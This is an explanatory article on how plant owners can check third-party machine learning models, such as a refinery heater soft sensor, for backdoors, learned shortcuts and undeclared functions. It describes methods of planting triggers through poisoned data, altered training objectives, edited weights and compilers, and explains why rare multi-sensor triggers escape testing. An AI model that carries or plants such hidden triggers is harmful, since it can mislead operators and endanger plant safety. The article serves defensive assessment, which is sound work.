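# Checking third-party machine learning models for hidden behaviour in critical industrial infrastructure

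## What does a vendor's model do in a plant, and what counts as hidden behaviour?

A machine learning model is software whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Refineries, chemical plants, power stations and water utilities buy such models from outside firms to estimate temperatures, predict breakdowns or move valves. The buyer did not train the model and often cannot open it, so it needs other evidence that the model does what the vendor claims and nothing else. The buyer can test the model's behaviour, scan it for signs of tampering, try to prove mathematically that certain outputs never occur, or trace where the model came from. The consequences of a wrong conclusion depend on what the model is connected to.

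### Control and safety in a plant

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Most of it runs simple control loops, in which a sensor measures something such as temperature, and a controller compares the reading with a target and adjusts a valve to reduce the difference. The usual controller is a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which calculates its correction from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. A distributed control system (DCS) runs hundreds of these loops and displays them to the operators. Many plants add advanced process control (APC), which coordinates several loops.

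Ordinary control sometimes fails because sensors drift and valves stick. Plants therefore have interlocks, automatic functions that block or stop an action when a set condition holds. For the worst hazards, the interlock belongs to a safety instrumented system (SIS), which has its own sensors, logic and valves. Engineers keep the SIS separate from ordinary control so that one fault cannot disable both.

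An SIS may do nothing for years. What counts is whether it acts on the day, and engineers express this as the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that a safety function does not act when the plant needs it. The international functional-safety standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that the plant calls on no more than once a year, which engineers call low-demand, the bands are these:

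| Level | PFD | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | one in 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | one in 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | one in 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | one in 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

This example uses an invented but typical fired heater in a refinery. It burns fuel gas in a large steel box, and crude oil flows through tubes inside the box on its way to distillation. If the tube metal runs too hot for long, it stretches and thins, and a tube that bursts pours oil into the fire. The oil cools the metal, but a crust of carbon (coke) can build up inside a tube and insulate the metal from the oil. The metal may then overheat while the oil leaving the heater looks normal. Thermometers fixed to the tubes cover only a few spots and do not last well.

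The refinery therefore buys a soft sensor, a model that estimates a quantity from other measurements. It reads ten sensors once a second, including those for fuel flow, oil flow, oil temperature and flue-gas oxygen, to estimate the tube-metal temperature. The firing controller uses the estimate to set the fuel valve. A separate trip, with its own sensors, logic and shut-off valve, cuts the fuel if the metal gets too hot.

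The model can affect safety even though the trip does not use it. Suppose the tubes reach the trip temperature once in ten years and the trip has a PFD of 0.005, which lies in the SIL 2 band. An overheating that the trip fails to stop then occurs 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years. Now suppose that, under some unknown condition, the model underestimates the tube temperature by 40 degrees, and the controller adds fuel to correct a shortfall that does not exist. If this drives the tubes to the trip temperature once a year, the interval falls from 2,000 years to 200, even though the trip itself has not changed. If it happens every month, the trip no longer counts as low-demand, and the bands above no longer apply. A smaller error that keeps the metal just below the trip point for months would wear out the tubes without setting anything off.

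### Where vendors' models work

Engineers often use the Purdue model to divide a plant's systems into levels: field devices such as sensors and valves (level 0), local controllers, supervisory systems and site-wide software (levels 1 to 3), and the business network (levels 4 and 5). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* uses these levels to map AI in operational technology (OT). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued this voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025 with the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the national cyber-security agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

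The agencies' map mostly places predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models in the business layers above. Some modern field controllers already run small pre-trained models, for instance to detect anomalies. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, a survey by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), separates methods that process live data and directly affect control commands from methods that only analyse data to support a person's decision. This distinction is more useful to a buyer than the level, because an error in the second kind of method can reach a valve only if a person acts on it.

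Most machine learning products sold to refineries only give advice. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, Honeywell is piloting an event predictor on the delayed coking unit, which cracks heavy residue into lighter products and coke. According to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*, the system has forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms. The magazine gives no count of false warnings or missed events, so the figure is weak evidence of reliability. Maintenance software ranks equipment by its risk of failure. Cosmo Oil agreed in October 2026 to try unreleased features of GE Vernova's maintenance package at its Japanese refineries, as Mynavi News reported in *コスモとGE、製油所の設備保全高度化に向けた覚書を締結* (2026). One feature lets the refinery's own engineers build models inside the vendor's product, which makes it less clear whether those models are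 the vendor's or the refinery's.

Optimisers work at the widest scale. Computer Weekly reported in *Saudi Aramco deploys AI refinery system with Emerson* that Saudi Aramco plans its refining with Emerson models that combine engineering equations with machine learning. The two companies claim prediction accuracy of up to 98.5% in key units. A planner who acts on a wrong forecast loses money on feedstock, but usually has time to notice the error.

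Reinforcement-learning controllers, by contrast, move valves. A developer builds one by letting the software try actions, usually in a simulator, and rewarding good results. The best-documented case is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes because neither PID nor APC could hold the liquid level and recover waste heat at once. A controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, ran the column for 35 days in early 2022. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023, after running it for nearly another year, and Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control.

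An ENEOS Materials manager told Yokogawa's user conference that by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems. His account appears in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. He said operators entered the model's recommendations by hand for six months before it was allowed to act alone. He added that fixed rules limit what it may do, the interlocks stay active, and operators can switch it off and return to the DCS.

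Since January 2024, an AI system has run a crude distillation unit at the Kawasaki refinery of ENEOS, the Japanese oil company. The system, which ENEOS developed with the software firm Preferred Networks, monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at once in a unit with as many as 930 sensors. ENEOS (2024) said the partners planned to sell it to other companies later. An undated company page, *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists the system as in regular operation, and in February 2026 ENEOS Holdings still presented the Kawasaki unit as a world first in *The Future Pioneered by the ENEOS Group* (2026). Yokogawa has also put several learning controllers into operation for acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reported 10% to 15% lower amine and steam use there, while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

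All of these results come from the firms that sell or run the systems. The results support the claim that learned controllers can run real units for years, but they are much weaker evidence that such controllers do nothing unwanted under rare conditions, since a plant that runs well seldom encounters those conditions. The deployments also fit poorly with official advice. At Yokkaichi, for example, the human can intervene but no longer approves each move. The CISA guidance advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because trouble can escalate before operators notice. When the NSA (2025) announced the guidance, it also called for a human in critical decisions.

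### Why nobody can read the weights

Many of these models are neural networks. Suppose the heater's model passes its ten readings through two layers of 64 units each. Each unit in these layers multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A last unit combines the second layer's 64 outputs into one temperature. The two layers and the last unit have 704 + 4,160 + 65 = 4,929 adjustable numbers, which engineers call the weights (constants included).

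To train the network, the vendor collects past sensor readings x together with the tube temperatures y that somebody measured at the time. It starts with random weights w and computes the average squared error over the N records:

L(w) = (1/N) · Σ (f(x, w) − y)²

Here f(x, w) is the network's estimate. For each weight, the training software works out whether a small increase would raise or lower L, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers L. After many thousands of rounds, the estimates fit the records. Nobody chose the value of any individual weight, such as number 3,112, or can say what it is for.

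An engineer can read the line of trip logic that closes the fuel valve above a stated temperature, and can also look for lines that should not be there. An unwanted rule in a network has no line of its own, because its effect may be spread over thousands of numbers that also produce the network's legitimate outputs. The error L covers only the recorded cases, so two sets of weights can fit the records equally well and disagree sharply on readings outside those records. Nothing in the training favours the harmless set. Researchers are developing tools to explain what networks do, but CISA and its partners call it an open question whether such tools would be adequate for OT.

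### Three kinds of hidden behaviour

Hidden behaviour is anything a model does, under some condition, that nobody told the buyer about and the buyer would not accept. The definition depends on what the vendor told the buyer. If the vendor of the heater model promises an estimate within 10 degrees over a stated range of firing rates and oil flows, a 40-degree error inside that range is a clear breach. A vendor that promises only "improved visibility" gives the buyer little to check the model against.

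A backdoor, sometimes called a Trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone added on purpose and that a particular input or condition, called the trigger, switches on. In the heater, a particular combination of fuel pressure and flue-gas oxygen might make the estimate drop by 40 degrees. On all other readings, the model would be as accurate as the vendor claims. Someone can plant a backdoor through the training data, the weights or the software around them.

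A model can learn a shortcut without anyone intending harm. Suppose that in the years covered by the vendor's training data, the tubes ran hot only when the burners fired hard. A network could then score well by estimating tube temperature from fuel flow and ignoring almost everything else. If coke later builds up in a tube at moderate firing, the metal heats up but the fuel flow stays the same, so the estimate doesn't change. The buyer gets the same 40-degree error that a backdoor would cause, though no attacker chose when it would happen.

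An undeclared function is something the product does besides its stated job, such as sending plant data to the vendor, accepting updates from outside or shutting down when a licence lapses. It usually sits in the program around the neural network, so even fully understanding the weights would not reveal it. Some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. CISA and its partners warn that a secretive vendor can keep the owner from seeing functions that connect to the outside or alter engineering workflows.

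Unfamiliar behaviour is not necessarily hidden behaviour. In Yokogawa's customer account, *"A world's first" is now routine*, staff recall that during the 35-day run at Yokkaichi, operators telephoned their manager to ask whether they could stop the AI because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. The staff came to regard these moves as know-how worth learning. They could judge the moves because they had an agreed target, which was to keep a liquid level within 5% of a set value.

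According to the same account, a new version of the control model started work in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, but Yokogawa had announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after such a shutdown. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. Still, an outsider cannot tell from them which model ran when, and a check on one version provides little evidence about the next.

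### Who could cause it

The vendor can cause all three kinds of hidden behaviour. It may add a remote connection for its own convenience, train the model carelessly, or plant a backdoor under pressure from a government whose laws it must follow. An insider at the vendor or the plant can tamper with training data or replace a model file. A supplier that sold the vendor a dataset, a partly trained network or a software library can pass on a backdoor without the vendor knowing. An intruder can break into any of these firms or the plant. The buyer can also cause shortcuts, because it often supplies the operating records and those records may cover only a narrow range of conditions.

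Intruders have already reached the most protected equipment in a plant. In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a site in the Middle East. The FBI, in *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), calls the site a petrochemical plant; CISA, in *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, calls it an oil refinery. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute. The attackers moved from the office network through the operational technology (OT) network into the safety instrumented system (SIS), which is meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. They altered the software in its controllers, Triconex devices made by Schneider Electric, and gained complete remote control of the system.

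The attack failed because bugs in the malware caused an anomaly. Several controllers detected it, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. Investigators found the malware only afterwards. The attackers later broke into a file server again to learn how the site had responded.

Triton shows that a capable group wanted control over a safety system and got it, in equipment with logic that engineers can read. It also weakens the assumption that the heater's trip will always be available to catch the model's errors. But Triton involved no machine learning, and it isn't evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a plant's model.

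### What the buyer gets to see

A buyer's options for checking a model depend on its access, which comes in roughly four levels.

| Access | What the buyer has | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | A connection to the vendor's computers | Answers to the inputs it sends |
| Sealed device | A box on site that it cannot open | Answers to inputs, and the box's network traffic |
| Weights | The model file and its structure | The numbers themselves, as well as the answers |
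| Training records | The data, training code and history of changes | How the numbers came about |

With a hosted service or a sealed device, the buyer has black-box access, meaning it can only send inputs and see outputs. A sealed device is better for the buyer, who can test it in private and, if it accepts no updates, keep using the same model that was tested. A vendor that hosts the model sees every test and can change the model afterwards. A buyer that has the weights has white-box access, which most scans for triggers and most mathematical proofs require.

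A buyer may get a model's training records without its weights, or the reverse. From the records, an engineer could notice that the heater's tubes never ran hot at moderate firing, and suspect before running any tests that the model had learned a shortcut. But the engineer can't tell from the records alone whether they describe the model the vendor delivered.

The purchase contract mostly determines the level of access, before any engineer sees the model. CISA and its partners advise owners to demand explicit details of AI features, a list of the product's software components, notice if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice, and a way to switch AI features off. They also suggest asking whether the product can run on site without a constant link to the vendor. Vendors don't have to agree to any of this, so a refinery with little bargaining power may end up with a model on the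 heater that it can't inspect and can test only by varying ten inputs and watching one temperature.

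## How does hidden behaviour get into a model, and has it been shown in industrial ones?

Before the heater's model estimates anything, different people collect the operating records, train the model, store the file of weights, and convert that file for the device in the plant. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps, and the step largely determines where an inspector could find the evidence.

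### Where an attacker can get in

An attacker who can add or alter training records can plant hidden behaviour without touching the model. Suppose a small share of the heater's records pair an unusual set of readings with a tube temperature that is 40 degrees too low. Training reduces the error over all the records, including the false ones, so the network learns the false pairing along with the correct ones. Researchers call this poisoning. Kim and colleagues distinguish it from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the model unchanged and alters its inputs once it is in service.

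Poisoning leaves traces in the training records, and an engineer who has them can look for tube temperatures that don't fit the heater's heat balance. But poisoned records don't always contain wrong answers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on hidden triggers that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began in 2020. It describes how test teams planted triggers in malware detectors without changing any labels, so checking the labels would have found no errors. The teams put the trigger only into harmless files, and the detectors learned to treat it as a sign that a file was harmless.

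A person who controls the training run can leave the records as they are and change what the software optimises. The heater's training minimises the error L(w). An attacker could make it minimise this instead:

L(w) + λ · T(w)

T(w) is small if the model does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present, and λ sets the weight of this goal relative to ordinary accuracy.

Reinforcement-learning controllers, like the one that moves valves at Yokkaichi, learn from a reward. Reese and colleagues report that they could often plant a backdoor in such software by changing only the reward. In one test, a simulated agent had to cross a grid without stepping on deadly squares. During training, the team rewarded it for stepping on one whenever five of them formed a cross in its view. Random layouts occasionally produce such a cross, so the trigger was a rare but legitimate input. For the heater,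 the equivalent would be an unusual but physically possible combination of readings, which no sensor check would reject.

Evidence of a changed training objective is in the training code and its change history, so a buyer who receives only the dataset won't see it. Repeating the training might expose the change, but a difference in the final weights would not prove it, because two untampered runs that start from different random weights also end with different weights.

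Someone who has the finished model file can change the weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe methods that overwrite a single association inside a language model using about 15 pairs of examples. An intruder would hardly need these methods for the heater, because its network has only 4,929 weights and takes little time to retrain. The file may not be hard to get either. The security company Trend Micro analysed 3,579 container registries, online stores for packaged software, for *Silent Sabotage* and extracted several AI models from registries left unprotected by their owners. By its account, it spotted the exposures before attackers used them. A direct edit leaves the training data and code unchanged, so inspecting them won't reveal it. The only trace is that the file differs from the one the vendor trained, and a buyer can establish that only if the vendor kept a reliable record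 of the original.

An attacker can also hide the behaviour in the model's structure, for example by adding a side path that runs from the fuel-pressure input straight to the output. Reese and colleagues left this method out because they consider it easier to find. Most models follow well-known published designs, so an inspector can ask the vendor to justify any departure. That argument is weaker for a plant, where a vendor may have designed its soft sensor from scratch and the buyer of a sealed device can't see the structure.

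The last opportunity to add hidden behaviour comes when the vendor prepares the model for its target device. A field controller often can't run the file that training produced, so a compiler translates it into a program for that chip, and the conversion often also rounds the weights. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in devices that read brain signals, treats backdoors added by a compiler as well established in wider security research. An inspector who studies only the vendor's original weights would miss a backdoor added this way. Running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the outputs helps somewhat, but rounding causes small differences anyway, and a large one appears only if the test inputs happen to include the trigger.

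### Experiments on industrial models

There is little evidence from industrial models. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), most research on attacking machine learning in industrial control systems has dealt with evasion rather than poisoning. The experiments that plant backdoors all do so by tampering with training, and most involve models that raise alarms.

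*Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Walita, Erba and colleagues, 2023) targets an autoencoder, a network that compresses its inputs, then tries to rebuild them. The autoencoder is trained only on normal operation, so it rebuilds normal readings well and unusual ones badly, and a large error raises an alarm. The data came from BATADAL, a public dataset based on a medium-sized water network with seven tanks, eleven pumps and five valves. The dataset has 48,107 rows of normal operation for training and 14 attacks for testing.

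Twelve of the 43 readings report whether a pump or valve is on or off, which allows 4,096 combinations, 4,008 of which never occurred in the training data. The researchers inserted one of these unused combinations into 2% to 20% of the training rows, alongside ordinary sensor readings, and the detector learned to treat it as normal. An intruder who later attacks the water network can falsify the on/off reports to show this combination, and the detector then tends not to raise an alarm.

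The measure of success was recall, the share of attack rows that the detector flags. In the best runs of the most effective design, average recall over the 14 attacks fell from 0.58 to 0.19, and two attacks went completely undetected. The widely quoted fall of 0.477 comes from a separate set of attack rows, of which a clean detector caught 99.9% and the backdoored ones caught 52.2% on average.

These detectors were less stealthy than they appear from the numbers. Even without the trigger, their recall on the ordinary test data was 0.465, compared with 0.597 for a clean detector. A buyer might still not notice, because it would have no clean detector to compare with. The attacker also had to falsify all twelve on/off reports. With the attacker limited to a single local controller, average recall fell only from 0.58 to 0.52. A simple rule that rejects pump combinations the plant never uses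 would have exposed the trigger.

The heater has no on/off inputs, only continuous ones such as flows and temperatures. Walita and colleagues also tried triggers made of sensor values, which worked less well, with the best cutting recall from 0.999 to 0.718. This is only weak reassurance about the heater, because they picked the sensors at random and soon moved on to the easier on/off triggers.

Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a model that classifies a simulated power distribution network, the IEEE 123-bus test feeder, as normal or faulty. The model matches a map of the network's electrical readings with a written description of the fault. They trained a second neural network alongside it to produce a trigger, which was meant to make the model classify faults as normal while changing the readings as little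 as possible.

Jean and Kuniyilh report that the attack works with 10% of the training data poisoned and grows stronger as the share rises. They chart its success but don't state a rate. On clean data, the backdoored model's accuracy was 0.84, against 0.87 for the clean model, a gap that a buyer could easily attribute to a slightly worse training run. But even the clean model misclassifies about one state in eight, so it poorly represents equipment a utility would rely on. The attacker also needs a great deal of access, including a part in the training and control of some of the grid's devices afterwards.

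In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained two physical commercial robot arms, a FANUC and an xArm, to sort and box parts by copying human demonstrations. They altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the total, so that the arm would drop its load mid-lift when a particular everyday workshop object was in the camera's view. Each figure below is out of ten runs of the backdoored model.

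| Task | Arm | Normal task completed, no trigger | Attack carried out, trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour sorting | FANUC | 8 | 9 |
| Colour sorting | xArm | 10 | 10 |
| Boxing parts | FANUC | 10 | 9 |
| Boxing parts | xArm | 9 | 8 |

Each cell in the table covers only ten runs, so eight successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Zhang and colleagues claim that the poisoning did not degrade normal performance, but they give no results for a clean model, so readers can't check this from the table.

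Two of their observations still matter for a plant. The bad movements stayed within the arm's limits on speed, torque and force, so a safety monitor that checks only those limits would not have detected them. The attack also still worked in three or four of five trials after further training on clean demonstrations, the obvious repair. An owner who finds a backdoor therefore can't assume that the vendor's next update will remove it.

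*Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* applies the same idea to a model that looks for flaws in steel. CEA-List's *SHM when cyberattacks cross the physical divide* (2026) reports that researchers at the French institute planted a backdoor in a system that detects defects in structures such as rails and bridges, and switched it on with a physical signal instead of malicious code. The institute calls this a world first. If the result holds up, an attacker may be able to use a backdoor without breaking into the sensor network, which was one of the barriers in the water and grid experiments.

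### How far the experiments carry over to the heater

The water and grid studies are limited by their use of public or simulated data and fairly small models. Model size is a minor problem, because industrial soft sensors are often small too. Simulated data are a larger problem, because real readings contain drift, noise and errors from stuck instruments, which could hide a trigger from an inspector, set it off by accident or stop it from working.

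The experiments assume that the attacker has access to training, which seems to be their most demanding assumption. An outsider would have to break into the vendor first, but the vendor, its staff and the firms that supply its data already have that access. The assumption is therefore realistic for a refinery that worries about its vendor.

In the robot study, the arm's movements change what its camera sees next. The water and grid models only classify readings, so their outputs don't affect their inputs. None of these experiments tests an estimate that a controller acts on. In the heater, a false low estimate makes the controller add fuel, which changes the fuel pressure and the flue-gas oxygen and may end the condition that triggered the backdoor. The error might then last only seconds, too short to heat thick steel much. An attacker could choose a condition that persists, but would need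 to know the heater well. The experiments show that someone with access to training can plant a backdoor in a model that reads industrial data, but it is still unknown whether that person could use one to reliably overheat a furnace tube.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Shortcuts that a model learns by accident can act much like triggers. Reese and colleagues call them "natural Trojans", though elsewhere in the report they prefer "natural vulnerabilities", because "Trojan" implies intent.

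The heater model could pick up a hidden behaviour from training data that covers only one fuel. Suppose the burners ran on the refinery's own hydrogen-rich fuel gas throughout the vendor's records, and nobody told the buyer that the records covered only this operating mode. The network learned how much heat a given flow of that gas releases, so it is accurate while the heater burns it. One winter the refinery runs short and switches to natural gas, which releases more heat per cubic metre. The same fuel flow now makes the tubes hotter than it did in the records, so the model underestimates their temperature.

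The TrojAI teams ran several searches for natural Trojans, which are triggers that arise by accident. In one, they took models that read traffic signs, some clean and some with planted triggers, and looked for a small patch on the sign that would make each model misread it consistently. Clean models had such patches too, but these worked no more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers worked almost every time. A patch of random noise in the same place had almost no effect, so the accidental triggers exploited specific weaknesses rather than general confusion. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. That conclusion rests on tests with images and on triggers that the teams had built to be reliable. A planted backdoor that worked only half the time would be harder to distinguish from an accidental weakness.

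Another test is easier to carry over to a plant. The team trained a model to identify buildings and facilities in over a million satellite images, then asked whether its error rate changed with circumstances that should make no difference, such as the hour or the cloud cover. They compared two groups of images of the same kind of facility using a standard score:

S = (p − p′) / √( p\*(1 − p\*) · (1/n + 1/n′) )

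Here p and p′ are the error rates in the two groups, n and n′ are the numbers of images in each, and p\* is the error rate of both groups combined. In a single comparison, a score above about 2 or below about −2 would rarely arise by chance. For military facilities, images taken between 8 and 9 a.m. scored −14.3 against those from the rest of the day.

Suppose the refinery applies this to the heater. On refinery gas, the model misses the measured temperature by more than 10 degrees in 100 of 5,000 well-spaced readings (2%). On natural gas, it does so in 36 of 400 (9%). That is 136 misses in 5,400 readings overall. The score is 0.07 / 0.0081, or about 8.6, so the model clearly behaves differently on natural gas.

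Such a comparison has limits. In the satellite study, the team tried many time windows and kept the one with the highest score, which inflates the result, although chance alone is very unlikely to produce a score of 14. The hour may also be a proxy for something else, such as the region or the satellite. In the refinery, the method needs reliable tube measurements in both modes, and somebody has to think of comparing fuels. The comparison is impossible if the heater has never burned natural gas.

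None of this shows whether anyone intended the error. A model's weights contain no record of intent, and some of TrojAI's detectors flagged clean models as sabotaged. Someone can also deliberately exploit a shortcut that a model learned by accident. Reese and colleagues imagine staff at a military base building a football pitch because they have worked out that a model treats pitches as a sign of a school. At the refinery, an insider who noticed the heater's weakness could trigger it by switching the fuel supply, without touching the model. A dishonest vendor could create the flaw by leaving the natural-gas records out of the training data. Every remaining record would be true, and the vendor could plausibly call the omission an oversight.

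The refinery's first step is to take the model off the firing controller, whether the flaw is a learned shortcut or was planted. Training on the missing records should fix a shortcut. If someone planted the flaw, the refinery also has to suspect everything else that person or firm supplied.

### Has it happened in a real plant?

A brief web search in October 2026 found no public report confirming a backdoor in a deployed industrial model. In the TrojAI findings, which concern AI in general, Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". They had tried detectors on models from public repositories and had not identified any coordinated attack on widely used systems.

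The real incidents they list are of other kinds. Attackers have uploaded model files containing ordinary malicious code, and spammers have gradually shifted what Gmail's filter treats as spam. According to press reports, an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged a model's training by altering code. The security firm Wiz broke into private models on Hugging Face, a large public platform for sharing models, and could have changed them. Kim and colleagues also open their survey of industrial AI with a real attack, in which spies misused a language model to break into organisations, but nobody had tampered with an industrial model.

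The lack of recorded cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but it would be stronger evidence if plants routinely looked for them. The Triton malware was discovered because its bugs shut down the plant, whereas a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. A refinery that found its soft sensor reading 40 degrees low would probably record the problem as a bad model, ask the vendor to retrain it, and never publish the case.

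## What can testing a model's behaviour prove?

A refinery that can only vary a model's ten inputs and see the one temperature it estimates can still learn a lot about the model. In every behavioural test, someone gives the model a set of readings and compares its estimate with a temperature that should be correct. The tests differ in where the readings and the comparison temperature come from, so they can catch different faults.

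### Five tests and the order to run them

CISA and its partners advise owners to begin on equipment set up only for testing, where they can repeat crude tests quickly. Owners should then move to realistic systems outside production, with real hardware in the loop. They should test the AI in production only after enough testing in these earlier stages. The guidance doesn't list tests for a fired heater, but the usual ones fit this order.

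Engineers start with replay because it needs few resources. They feed the model several years of stored readings and compare its estimates with the tube thermometer readings from the same times. Replay catches poor accuracy and mixed-up units. It also catches learned shortcuts if the stored readings cover conditions in which those shortcuts fail.

Replay can't show what the heater would have done with the model in charge, because the old controller was setting the fuel valve when the data was recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026) discuss the same difficulty with a self-driving car's safety monitor in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If the monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the log doesn't show whether the car needed to brake, so an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking. Similarly, if a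 low estimate from the model would have made the controller add fuel, the heater's later readings don't show what would have happened next. Engineers can still score each estimate, but they can't use replay to observe its effect on the heater.

Salako and Muhammad also show that coarse logs, which record a failure but not its type, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The refinery should therefore record whether each bad estimate was too high, which wastes production, or too low, which adds fuel when a tube is already hot.

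A heat balance can rule out some estimates of a tube's temperature without a thermometer. The heat from the burning fuel must go into the oil, up the stack or out through the walls, so an engineer can calculate how much passes through each square metre of tube. Suppose it is 40 kilowatts, and the layer of oil next to the wall makes the metal one degree hotter for each kilowatt. With the oil at 350 degrees, a clean tube runs at about 390, so an estimate of 370 is physically impossible. A crust of coke that adds another degree per kilowatt raises the metal to 430, but the heat balance is the same for both tubes, so a backdoor that changed 430 to 390 would pass the check. A mass balance, which compares the oil entering with the oil leaving, mostly catches faulty flow meters, which keeps engineers from blaming the model for bad input.

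A simulator calculates the heater's behaviour from engineering equations. It lets engineers test upsets that nobody would cause on purpose in a real heater, such as a stopped oil pump, a lost burner, or coke building up at moderate firing. A model that has learned the fuel-flow shortcut will fail the coke test. But the simulator's results are only as accurate as its equations. If the vendor trained the model on the same simulator, agreement between the model and the simulator proves little.

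In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the delivered device and the real controller receive simulated sensor signals, and the controller's fuel-valve signal goes back into the simulation. This exposes faults that the original model file doesn't have, such as conversion errors, delays, or an estimate that freezes when a sensor drops out. It also shows what happens when the controller acts on a wrong estimate. Engineers can record the device's network traffic, cut its internet connection and set its clock forward to look for undeclared functions. Physical effects matter here because steel takes time to heat. CISA and its partners note that virtual controllers can speed up testing where such effects don't matter.

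Finally, the model runs alongside the plant on live readings, and engineers log its estimates while the existing instruments keep controlling the fuel. This catches drift, sensor noise and seasonal changes that a simulator may leave out, at almost no risk. In a version of this stage at the Yokkaichi column, operators entered the model's recommendations by hand for six months. But this stage mostly tests the model under ordinary conditions, and because its estimates don't control the fuel, its errors never affect its later inputs.

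### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the model passes every test. How much that proves depends on the number of tests, and the calculation is short. Let p be the probability that the model fails on any one demand, meaning one separate occasion on which the plant needs a correct answer. If demands are independent, the chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The refinery looks for the value of p at which such a clean run would have a chance of only 5%:

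(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. The numbers below come from the exact formula, and the last column assumes that each simulated upset takes ten minutes.

| Claim about the PFD | Demands without failure | Time in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 | 299 | 2 days |
| below 0.001 | 2,995 | 21 days |
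| below 0.0001 | 29,956 | 208 days |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed from 299 to 473. If the vendor then retrains the model to remove the fault, the refinery has a new model and has to start the tests again.

The 95% means that a model worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It is not the probability that this particular model is good enough, which also depends on what the refinery knew before the test.

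The readings' independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a plant. At one reading a second, the heater's model processes 2,995 readings in about 50 minutes, but 50 minutes of steady running shouldn't count as proof, because each reading is nearly a copy of the one before. A whole day may contain only a handful of different situations. Engineers have to count situations rather than readings, and deciding where one situation ends and the next begins takes judgement.

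The statistics are sensitive to that judgement. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite work in which small departures from independence had a large effect on the result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if a cautious assessor starts with weak evidence and can't rule out that tests resemble one another, more clean runs can eventually lower the confidence they can justify. The successes may only mean that the tests keep repeating one easy case. But in a case from *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), a cautious allowance for dependence hardly changes the answer.

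For a model in continuous use, the bound is measured in operating time instead of number of demands. To support a claim that dangerous errors occur less than once in ten years, the refinery would have to monitor the model for about thirty years without seeing one.

### Why a trigger escapes

The bound limits how often the model fails on demands that arrive in the way the test demands arrived. A trigger can be far rarer than that. Suppose its condition has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring at each reading. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the chance of meeting the condition at least once is

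1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^31,536,000 ≈ 0.03

The model would pass a full year of testing about 97 times in 100.

An attacker can easily make a trigger much rarer by adding sensors to it. If each sensor's reading must fall in a chosen band covering 1% of its range, and the readings are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, each extra sensor divides the chance of setting off the trigger by a hundred.

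| Sensors in the trigger | Chance per reading | Average wait at one reading a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 3 hours |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 12 days |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 years |
| 5 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 300 years |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 3 trillion years |

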